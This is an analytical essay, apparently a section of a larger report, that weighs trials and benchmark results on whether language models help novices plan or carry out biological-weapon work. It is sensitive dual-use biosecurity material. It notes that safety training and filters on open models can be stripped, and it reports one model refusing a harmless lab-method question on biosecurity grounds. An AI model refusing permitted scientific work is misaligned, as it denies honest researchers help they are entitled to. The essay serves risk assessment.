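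The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) said the RAND and OpenAI trials suggested that models were no more helpful than internet search. It also said that the trials had small samples and used only ordinary models, and that none was conclusive. Both descriptions are accurate, but people who cited the trials in support of open release usually repeated only the first.

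### Questions that experts cannot look up

Whole attack plans are slow to write and hard to score, so researchers also use question sets with fixed answers. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions on practical laboratory methods and why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and checked the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on this test even with internet access, according to Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The marking is strict, so the low score does not mean that virologists barely know their subject. In the test's usual format, each question lists four to ten statements, and a person scores only by selecting every true statement and no false one. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the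 time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time. Random guessing would succeed on about 6% of questions with four statements and 0.1% of those with ten.

The result still counts against the reply that anyone can look the information up. If experts with a search engine get most of these questions wrong, a beginner with the same one is unlikely to do better. Each piece of the knowledge may well have been mentioned publicly somewhere, but people can't find it when they need it.

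Defenders can reasonably answer that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while a real attacker could spend weeks. They can also answer that the questions were deliberately difficult, so failing them does not show that a person lacks the knowledge for some simpler dangerous task. The test therefore refutes "you can just look it up" as a general statement about laboratory problems, but it does not show which of those problems an attacker would have to solve.

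### Novices with models in 2025

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had several leading models of 2025. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants worked on eight sets of tasks, one of which was the Virology Capabilities Test, and could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those without models had to avoid the AI summaries that search engines display.

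Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were about 3.5 times as likely to answer correctly. By either measure, the gain is far larger than any in the 2024 trials, and the interval makes chance an unlikely explanation.

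On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Experts, who could use anything except models and colleagues, scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, and experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The exception was a test of general molecular biology, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

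Ten of the 57 participants, with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternately with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each usually did one longer computing task. The most striking comparisons with experts therefore rest on ten people. Most of them were paid staff, and some of the 57 had experience in testing language models, so they may have been beginners in biology but practised users of AI, and ordinary people might gain less from the models.

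The only task on which models made no statistically significant difference was a difficult design problem in virology. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper that described the underlying method. Novices averaged 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the hardest part of the task, finding it. That would fit the view that models help mainly by locating and selecting public information. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

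Other parts of the data suggest that the models did more than a search engine does. Participants most often said that the models helped most by explaining concepts, followed by finding information, and only 12% named detecting errors. But when Zhang and colleagues used software to classify the written answers, the correction of major errors rose by 37 percentage points with a model, while independent research and explanation hardly changed. If that classification is right, the help that mattered most was correcting errors, which participants underrated and a textbook cannot do for its reader.

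The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, about twice the assisted novices' score. Many participants checked the models' answers, which could lower their scores if they rejected correct ones. Assisted novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without models.

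Nearly 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards, even though they were using closed models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because many of the questions were about legitimate laboratory work and a developer might reasonably allow them. The finding does support the point in *Propaganda or Science* that people can learn a lot of relevant biology from a closed model without asking anything it would refuse.

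### What open models scored in 2026

The help in that study came mostly from closed models, so by itself it could not show that open ones were good enough. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the company's own open-weight model, Beam, and 12 other open models on four sets of biology questions. The models answered without a search engine or any other tool.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model |
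|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems, with written answers | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, questions without images | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

All 13 open models beat the expert reference on both the human-pathogen test, where they scored from 48.3% to 61%, and general molecular biology, where the lowest score was 43.2%. In 2025, the novices using the best closed models of the time scored 41.3% on an earlier round of the human-pathogen test. Allowing for changes in the questions, open models alone now appear to do better than those novices did.

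The strict marking understates what the experts know and exaggerates the gap between them and the models. On questions with five statements, a rise from 22% to 52% corresponds to judging about 88% of statements correctly instead of 74%, which is a real advantage but not a vast one. The expert scores are also only a rough basis for comparison, because the biologists answered selected questions matched to their own fields, while the models answered all of them.

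These models had no internet connection, which matters more for LeCun's argument. A person with a downloaded copy can get answers that experts with Google usually fail to find, on a computer that nobody monitors. This does not disprove the content claim, since the models presumably learned the answers from public text or worked them out from it. But even if the information is all in the textbooks, we can't assume that someone reading them could find the answers.

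Refusals would also hinder users less than they did in RAND's trial. Reflection AI put 398 high-risk biological requests to the released versions of the same 13 models, before anyone had tried to remove their safety training. Three models, including Beam, refused between 61% and 77% of the requests, and each of the other ten refused 36% or less.

Question tests can't show how much a model helps the person who uses it. Reflection AI makes this point about three of its four tests, and its own small trial with people compared Beam with another open model rather than the internet. A high score suggests that a model could be a knowledgeable tutor, but it doesn't show whether the people it teaches would write better plans.

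### Whole plans since 2025

Anthropic has tested this repeatedly on its closed Claude models. In a trial it described in March 2025, novices did somewhat better with a model than without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Two months later it reported larger effects. On plans for acquiring a biological weapon, novices with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and novices with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

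In a comparison of earlier studies, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that the groups in the May trial had only 8 to 10 people each and that Anthropic reported no test of significance. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The result was still one reason Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards than earlier models.

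The company then tested biologists with doctorates. In late 2025 it reported that they scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone on a virus-reconstruction planning task. In 2026 it ran a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, though the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

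The ratio in the Mythos trial is 1.7, down from 2.53 a year earlier, but this does not mean that the newer model helped less, because the participants had far more training and the task was different. Their starting score also limited the ratio, since a group that averages 0.37 without help can improve at most 2.7 times before reaching the perfect score of 1. The later trials add evidence that models help people who already know the field, who should gain least according to the textbook claim.

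The largest trial points partly the other way. Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, collected plans from 527 non-experts in the most detailed study of the subject from July 2026. Participants who planned chemical, biological or radiological attacks had each passed at least one relevant university-level course but had not completed a degree in the field. Some participants wrote a plan in six hours with the internet, and others wrote one in six hours with an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. A third group wrote a plan without the model and returned on another day to improve it with the model. Four to six experts then scored each plan without knowing whether a model had been used.

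To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and amount to at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. Radiological plans met this standard, but biological, chemical and nuclear plans did not. Chemical plans did improve on some practical measures when people revised them, but not in their science.

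These results are the best recent evidence for LeCun's side, at least for biology. The experts thought the model's teaching reached their own level in 19% of the biological cases, but the plans did not become materially better. The technical experts gave model-assisted biological plans an average chance of only 7% of leading to the release of an agent.

Several differences could explain why Amazon and Anthropic got different results in biology. Amazon set a demanding standard and would have counted an improvement too small or uneven to meet it as no material uplift. Its participants had hours to learn an unfamiliar subject, while Anthropic's later participants already had doctorates. The models may also have differed in ability. Krishna and colleagues describe a study of Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite by the same consultancy, with nearly 800 participants and the same radiological result, so the two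 reports may be about the same model. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well below the best open models of late 2026.

In response to the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model and strengthened the filters on its service, and a repeat of the test then found no material uplift. The developer of an open-weight model could also retrain its model before release, but it could not stop users from undoing the retraining or running the model without filters.

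### From a good plan to a finished product

All of these scores are graders' opinions of a text, and a text can improve without the plan it describes becoming more dangerous. Models write at length, and OpenAI suspected that participants with GPT-4 scored higher for completeness partly because the model listed details that others had found but left out. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem and showed some of the largest gains, so length cannot account for the whole effect.

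An average score is also a poor guide to whether a plan would work, because one serious mistake can ruin it. Anthropic's average scores were 0.37 without the model and 0.64 with it. Suppose, unrealistically, that each figure were the chance of getting each of ten essential steps right. A participant would then get the whole plan right about once in 21,000 attempts without the model and once in 87 with it. But the published averages are also consistent with every plan containing the same fatal mistake, in which case the model would have raised the average score without making an attack more likely.

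The studies also didn't test how the participants' mistakes would play out in practice. A wrong instruction lowers a written plan's score by a few points, but in a laboratory it can waste weeks or produce a failure that teaches the person something. Mouton and colleagues expected the practical work to be harder than the planning, and OpenAI warned that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Gupta and colleagues describe their experts' estimates of success as projections, since nobody could ethically carry out the plans.

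The trials on paper show that models can make people much better at answering biological questions and, in some trials, at planning. They don't show how much of that help carries over to work with equipment and living cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that, in a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, novices with models were no more likely to finish their work than novices without them.

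## Studies in the laboratory: does the help carry over to physical work?

To learn whether a model's help carries over to physical work, researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory, give some of them a model, and compare how many in each group finish their tasks. Such trials take months and need trained supervisors and harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, so researchers have published very few.

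### Eight weeks with 153 novices

The largest laboratory study is the 2025 trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of practice in the relevant methods. It randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the network blocked every language model. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

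Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together they simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants also did a warm-up exercise in handling small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring genetic material. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no scientific instructions. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

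The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that might have preferred a reassuring result, partly funded the trial, but these precautions left little room for it to influence the outcome.

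About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject. Many were therefore new to laboratory work but not to biology, unlike the people with backgrounds in English or philosophy who answered questions for Zhang and colleagues.

The table combines the trial's main results with the task-by-task figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

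| Task | Success with models and internet | Success with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The only statistically significant difference was in growing cells, and only among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. In that group, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. Among all 153 participants, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

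### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Four of the 77 people with models completed all the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. Success was about a fifth less common among people with models (a risk ratio of 0.79), but with so few successes, chance could have reversed the direction of the difference. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, which would have suggested that models help.

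The researchers therefore give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without models, a ratio of 0.24 would mean that 1.6% succeed with them, and 2.62 would mean about 17%.

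"No significant difference" means only that this interval includes 1, the ratio at which models have no effect. To rule out a difference that matters, the trial would have needed a narrow interval around 1, such as 0.9 to 1.1, and it was far too small to produce one.

The trial was also too small to detect many effects that would matter. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if models doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

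The trial does provide evidence against very large effects. With a fivefold increase, about 25 of the people with models would have succeeded, but only four did. Even a ratio of 3.5, roughly what Zhang and colleagues found for questions on paper, lies outside the interval.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) If the statistical model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying inside this interval, and there is about an 86% chance that language models help at all.

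For the three core tasks together, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw count pointed the other way. People with models did better in most of the separate tasks, which had more successes to count, and the method uses those results. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it uses much more of the data than a comparison of four people with five.

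The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices a little in the laboratory, and very probably did not help them enormously. This result supports the effort claim much better than the results of paper-based studies do. It does not establish the harm claim, because a 1.4-fold uplift would make attacks by novices 40% more likely to succeed, all else being equal, and the trial can't rule out a larger uplift.

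Five beginners in the internet group, with no teacher and no language model, finished all three core tasks in eight weeks. This supports the view that public sources are enough for some people, but it also means that a lack of laboratory experience does not stop everyone. However, Active Site gave them advantages that an attacker would lack by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the work.

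### Progress short of success

When nearly everyone fails, counting only the people who finish hides how far the others got. Someone who never chose a method and someone who failed at the last step both count as failures, but the second is much more likely to succeed given another month.

The researchers therefore divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with models did better on 21 of them, all but the final step in joining the DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. In a second statistical analysis that allowed for this, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

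People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The researchers found no significant difference in speed on the other tasks. Six days would matter little to someone with unlimited time, but faster progress may keep a person from giving up or running out of money.

Despite these figures, participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The researchers suggest that watching a demonstration is a better way to learn some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This finding favours the defenders of open models, since both groups could use YouTube.

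Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them. The second group could only imagine the benefit. Many people who argue about uplift without having watched a beginner try to use a model at the bench may be doing the same.

The researchers had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, but over half of the people with only the internet managed it. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that a beginner can pick up basic laboratory skills in weeks. Far more people failed to join pieces of DNA, even though much of that task is done on a computer.

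### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why. Before starting the practical work on the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set of 17 and decide how to join them. A language model ought to be good at this, because the answer depends entirely on reading the sequences.

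Many of the people with models who appeared to have asked for the right materials had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had suggested that requesting materials went well, because 56 of the 60 people with models who did so appeared to have asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 made the correct products, so the other 44 seemed to have failed because they were clumsy or inexperienced at physical work.

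| People with models in the DNA task | Number |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 of the 56 people were on the right track in their last attempt, so only they had any chance of succeeding in the practical part. Twelve did, which is 41% of the 29 and 21% of all 56. The models had often given wrong advice, and beginners would have had trouble noticing.

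If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result will go out of date as developers train models to make fewer errors. The result may hold for years if the main obstacle was users' lack of manual skill, which training a model can't fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes, and that the 2025 models did much worse on badly worded questions, which beginners are likely to ask.

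By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the success rate. If all 60 people who asked for materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, that would be about 25 people, or 32% of the group, compared with the 16% who actually succeeded and 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 29 people who got the design right may also have been more careful at the bench. Most of them still failed. The reanalysis shows that inexperience at the bench was a considerable barrier, though not the only one.

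It also covers only the advice, not how people perform with it. A model that answers the old questions correctly would probably have helped those participants more, but nobody will know how much until new beginners use it in a laboratory. SecureBio had reason to look for another explanation of the result, because it has argued publicly that lack of laboratory experience is a weak barrier, but the notebooks support the explanation it found.

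The way people used the 2025 models may also have affected their results. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, even though a photograph can show a model something that a beginner does not know how to describe. Neither heavier users nor people who uploaded more images were significantly more successful at growing cells.

### Smaller studies

The results of an earlier pilot study were more favourable to models. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. None of them had done this kind of work before. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

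Three of the five people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. That is a risk ratio of 3, but if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper reports that after a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had succeeded. The figure of three conflicts with the paper's own account, in which only two people without the model succeeded, one at each attempt.

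Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the study did not measure what beginners can do alone. The study's observations are more useful than its counts. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found video and audio distracting and went back to text. The o1 model did not have the red-button problem, but some of its answers were so long and detailed that they slowed people down.

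The two studies chose tasks with opposite problems. At Los Alamos, most people without a model could eventually do the work, leaving little room for a model to improve the result. In the Active Site trial, so few people finished that the main comparison depended on nine people. A good task would fall between these in difficulty, but it is hard to find without first testing many beginners. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should give up on statistical significance and record in detail where people get stuck. That is sensible for a study of ten people, but it would leave policy debates relying on anecdotes. The Active Site trial shows that a study can collect both statistical evidence and detailed records.

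The British government has run trials but published few details. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. Those who used it more were more likely to succeed, which is not what Active Site found. The report does not give the number of novices who took part or estimate how many would have succeeded without a model. Heavier users may also have succeeded because they were more persistent.

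In a separate study of written tasks, the institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions, compared with people who had only the internet. Its staff then tested some AI-generated instructions in a real laboratory and confirmed that they could work. This partly answers the complaint that graders judge only how a text reads. But trained people carried out these tests to check the text, while Active Site's novices had to do everything themselves.

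### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the outcome of the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions for the three core tasks with what happened.

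| | With models and internet | Internet alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do, the virologists by the most. People who find a procedure routine may forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups are not statistically reliable.

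The virologists predicted the ratio of success rates better than the rates themselves. The ratio of their median forecasts implies that they expected models to raise the success rate by a third, which is almost exactly the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. The superforecasters were better at predicting how many people would finish, but their figures imply a larger effect of models. All of the predicted ratios lie within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result was a surprise mainly because so few people finished, and it hardly tests what the forecasters believed about the proportional effect of models.

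Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although 30 of them did not change their estimate and nine raised it.

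The forecasters then imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices with models succeed, compared with 5% of those without. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the higher figure held every year, it would mean one extra outbreak of this size every 250 years.

The estimated risk only about doubles because novices are not its only source. Suppose novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3%, and accidents, trained attackers and governments for the other 0.2. Making novices five times as successful raises their share to 0.5 points, for a total of 0.7%. A tenfold uplift would give 1.2%, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3% when they imagined half of the novices with models succeeding. Their answers are consistent with novices accounting for about a third of the 0.3%. Nobody asked the forecasters to divide the risk this way,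 and some may have thought that a model good enough to help beginners so much would also help experts.

These numbers are opinions about something that has never happened in this form. Before the trial, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The numbers still show how informed people connect the effort claim with the harm claim. A large uplift among novices would make them noticeably more worried, but their estimate of the danger would not rise in proportion.

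After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with access to models to succeed in a repeat using 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. That is slow progress, given how many of the 2025 models' mistakes newer models already avoid. Parry and colleagues note that scores on AI tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

### What the trial says about open models

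Participants in the Active Site trial used only closed models, but with the safety classifiers turned off. These are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone who runs an open model can leave such filters out, so in this respect the trial resembled the use of an open model of the same ability. Its result is therefore better evidence about open models than that of RAND's 2024 trial, whose participants lost time to refusals.

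The UK AI Security Institute, using outside data, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones at the time. On that estimate, open models reached the level of the models used in the trial between late 2025 and spring 2026. For open models released before then, the trial supports the claim that they added little to what novices could already do in a laboratory with the internet. It supports this claim much less for the open models of December 2026, which are probably better than anything the participants used.

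The gap may be even smaller when researchers use the models for ordinary biology. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test in which a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on one harmless question about a laboratory method. The two best open models scored 85%, and one of them took under four minutes and cost five cents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on grounds of biosecurity. One question graded by one person isn't enough to rank the models, but the example shows how a closed model's safeguards can make an open one more useful even to honest scientists.

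Luca Righetti, whose estimates of attack risk appeared earlier, was a senior author of the trial and drew lessons from it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti thinks money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a study, partly because adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. Developers release models much faster than researchers can run trials, and four frontier models came out during this one. He proposes large trials about twice a year, with quick tests of each new model in between.

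Righetti points out that this schedule suits only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can strengthen the safeguards after a few months of higher risk. The developer of an open model can't do this, so the evidence has to come before the release.

Trials of closed models could give early warning about open ones, much as NTIA hoped, but researchers would have to report urgent findings much faster. Active Site's participants worked from June to August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, nearly eight months after the start. By then open models had probably caught up with the closed ones tested, or were about to, so a worrying result would have come too late to influence many of their releases.

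Righetti also warns against treating such a trial as a measure of the worst case. The trial tests the model and the beginner together, and many beginners are slow to learn how to use a model well. Tools built months after a model's release may also make it more helpful. Anyone can build such tools for an open model, and a trial at release would not include them.

### Trained people and automated laboratories

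No public laboratory trial seems to have measured what models add for people who already have scientific training, the people whom models might make most dangerous. Nor does any seem to have repeated the Active Site trial with 2026 models. In that trial, the researchers found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more or less from models, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and very few participants had much experience.

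Righetti wants researchers to start planning trials with experts now, because these will be harder to run than trials with beginners. Experts are difficult to recruit and can already do the standard tasks that challenge a beginner. To find out what a model adds, researchers would need to set new problems, for which success is harder to define and the results may be dangerous to publish. Until someone runs such trials, the only evidence on trained people comes from studies of written plans, in which models did help biologists with doctorates.

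Automation could make the hands-on barrier less important for everyone. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which discusses the Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues, describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or machines at a commercial laboratory carry it out. The novice would then benefit from the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on paper and avoid most of the practical work on which Active Site's participants failed. However, the laboratory could refuse or report a suspicious order.

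Such laboratories still need a lot of human work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a system in Shanghai that turns plain-language requests into DNA experiments. People built and configured it, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. It did not work with living cells. Its makers did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work, or how much it would help them.

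## Compared with what: textbooks, web search or the last open model

Most of the trials described so far compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Companies that release strong open models now tend to compare each new model with open models that anyone can already download. A model can look harmless in the second comparison and still help a beginner far more than a book or a search engine would.

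Suppose 20% of beginners complete a harmless laboratory task with a new open model. The table compares that 20% with four baselines, using invented figures.

| What beginners would otherwise use | Success rate with it | Uplift from the new model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook | 5% | 15 points | 4 |
| Web search | 10% | 10 points | 2 |
| Last year's best open model | 19% | 1 point | 1.05 |
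| An equally good rival that is already public | 20% | None | 1 |

The first two rows show how much the model helps, which is what the effort claim is about. The last two show how much one more release changes, which matters for the harm claim. A company can therefore show that its model adds nothing beyond what a rival's model already offers without supporting the view that models add nothing to textbooks.

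Real scores follow the same pattern. On the test about laboratory work with human pathogens, Reflection AI's model Beam scored 30 percentage points above the expert reference, about 13 points above the weakest of the 12 other open models, and 0.3 points above the strongest.

### From the internet to rival models

In 2024 both OpenAI and Meta ran trials that compared their models with the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which proposed the six-step framework, leaves the choice of baseline open and even allows hypothetical ones, such as a more restricted release of the same model.

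OpenAI changed its approach in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company modified the model to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the result with three open models from Chinese developers and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Because a developer can do little after releasing the weights, they emphasized "differential harm" more than OpenAI had in earlier releases. This is the change relative to existing technology.

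The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It generally beat the other open models, but mostly by a small margin. On outside tests by SecureBio, it averaged 3 to 5 points more than a DeepSeek model with web access. The clearest gap was on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, where even the unmodified gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing what models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

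OpenAI did not modify the other open models in the comparison the way it modified gpt-oss. If it had, they would probably have scored higher, which would have made gpt-oss's contribution look even smaller. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about its own release. But the study therefore did not show how dangerous someone could make the other open models of the time, which matters for deciding whether open models as a whole have become too capable.

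Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly compares an open-weight coding model with three open models from 2025, including gpt-oss. On three tests of practical biology, the new model scored about as well as human experts but lower than all of the other three. On the human-pathogen test, for example, it scored 31.2%, compared with 31% for experts and between 33.2% and 48.1% for the other models. Meta rated the model's risk as "moderate" and judged that releasing it was unlikely to make biological or chemical threats meaningfully worse.

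With a different baseline, the same scores could have supported a warning that anyone can now download a model with a specialist's knowledge of practical biology. Meta did not compare the model with people using a textbook or the web. It also did not test modified versions, because it assumed malicious users would not be experts in language models. That assumption is weak, since one expert can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else, as happened with Llama 2.

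In August 2025 gpt-oss was the model being assessed, but it then became part of the baseline for Meta's coding model, and later for Beam. The baseline rose quickly as newer models joined it. On the human-pathogen test, the highest score among the four models in Meta's report was 48.1%, while the lowest among the 13 in Reflection AI's report was 48.3%. The questions changed somewhat between the two reports, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

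Cost may explain part of the shift. Companies can test models against each other with little more than computing time, whereas comparing a model with the internet takes participants, weeks of work and expert graders. The Swiss team behind Apertus, however, still compared its model with web search in 2026.

### Beam's rating and its human trial

Reflection AI released Beam in November 2026 and rated it "Limited" for biological and chemical weapons. The company defines this as not materially shifting the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expanding the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating therefore depends partly on what other companies have released.

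Reflection AI based the biological rating partly on a trial with people. An outside provider recruited participants with no background in science or technology and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model. None knew which model they had. They had five hours and only the model to help them write a plan for making a dangerous virus in a laboratory. An expert then scored the plans.

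| | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 8 | 9 |
| Highest score | 56 | About 4 |

The Kimi K3 group's much higher average comes mostly from one person, who scored 56, about 85% of the group's points. Without that person, the average would have been about 1.1. The other 19 participants scored only about 14 points between them, so whichever group included that person would have had the higher average. If the two models were equally helpful, that person would still have landed in the Kimi K3 group half the time by chance. The difference is therefore very weak evidence of a safety advantage for Beam. Reflection AI describes it as evidence of a slight advantage, though it acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant.

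Kimi K3 was reasonable to compare Beam with when judging whether Beam would make matters worse, since anyone could already download Kimi K3. But the company also concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial could not measure uplift, because it had no group that worked without a model.

The low scores partly make up for this. If a plan cannot score below zero, a group with only the internet could not have averaged below zero either, so the average uplift in this trial was at most 6.6 points for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam. This gives defenders of open models some support, because most people with no scientific training made no measurable progress in five hours with a strong open model.

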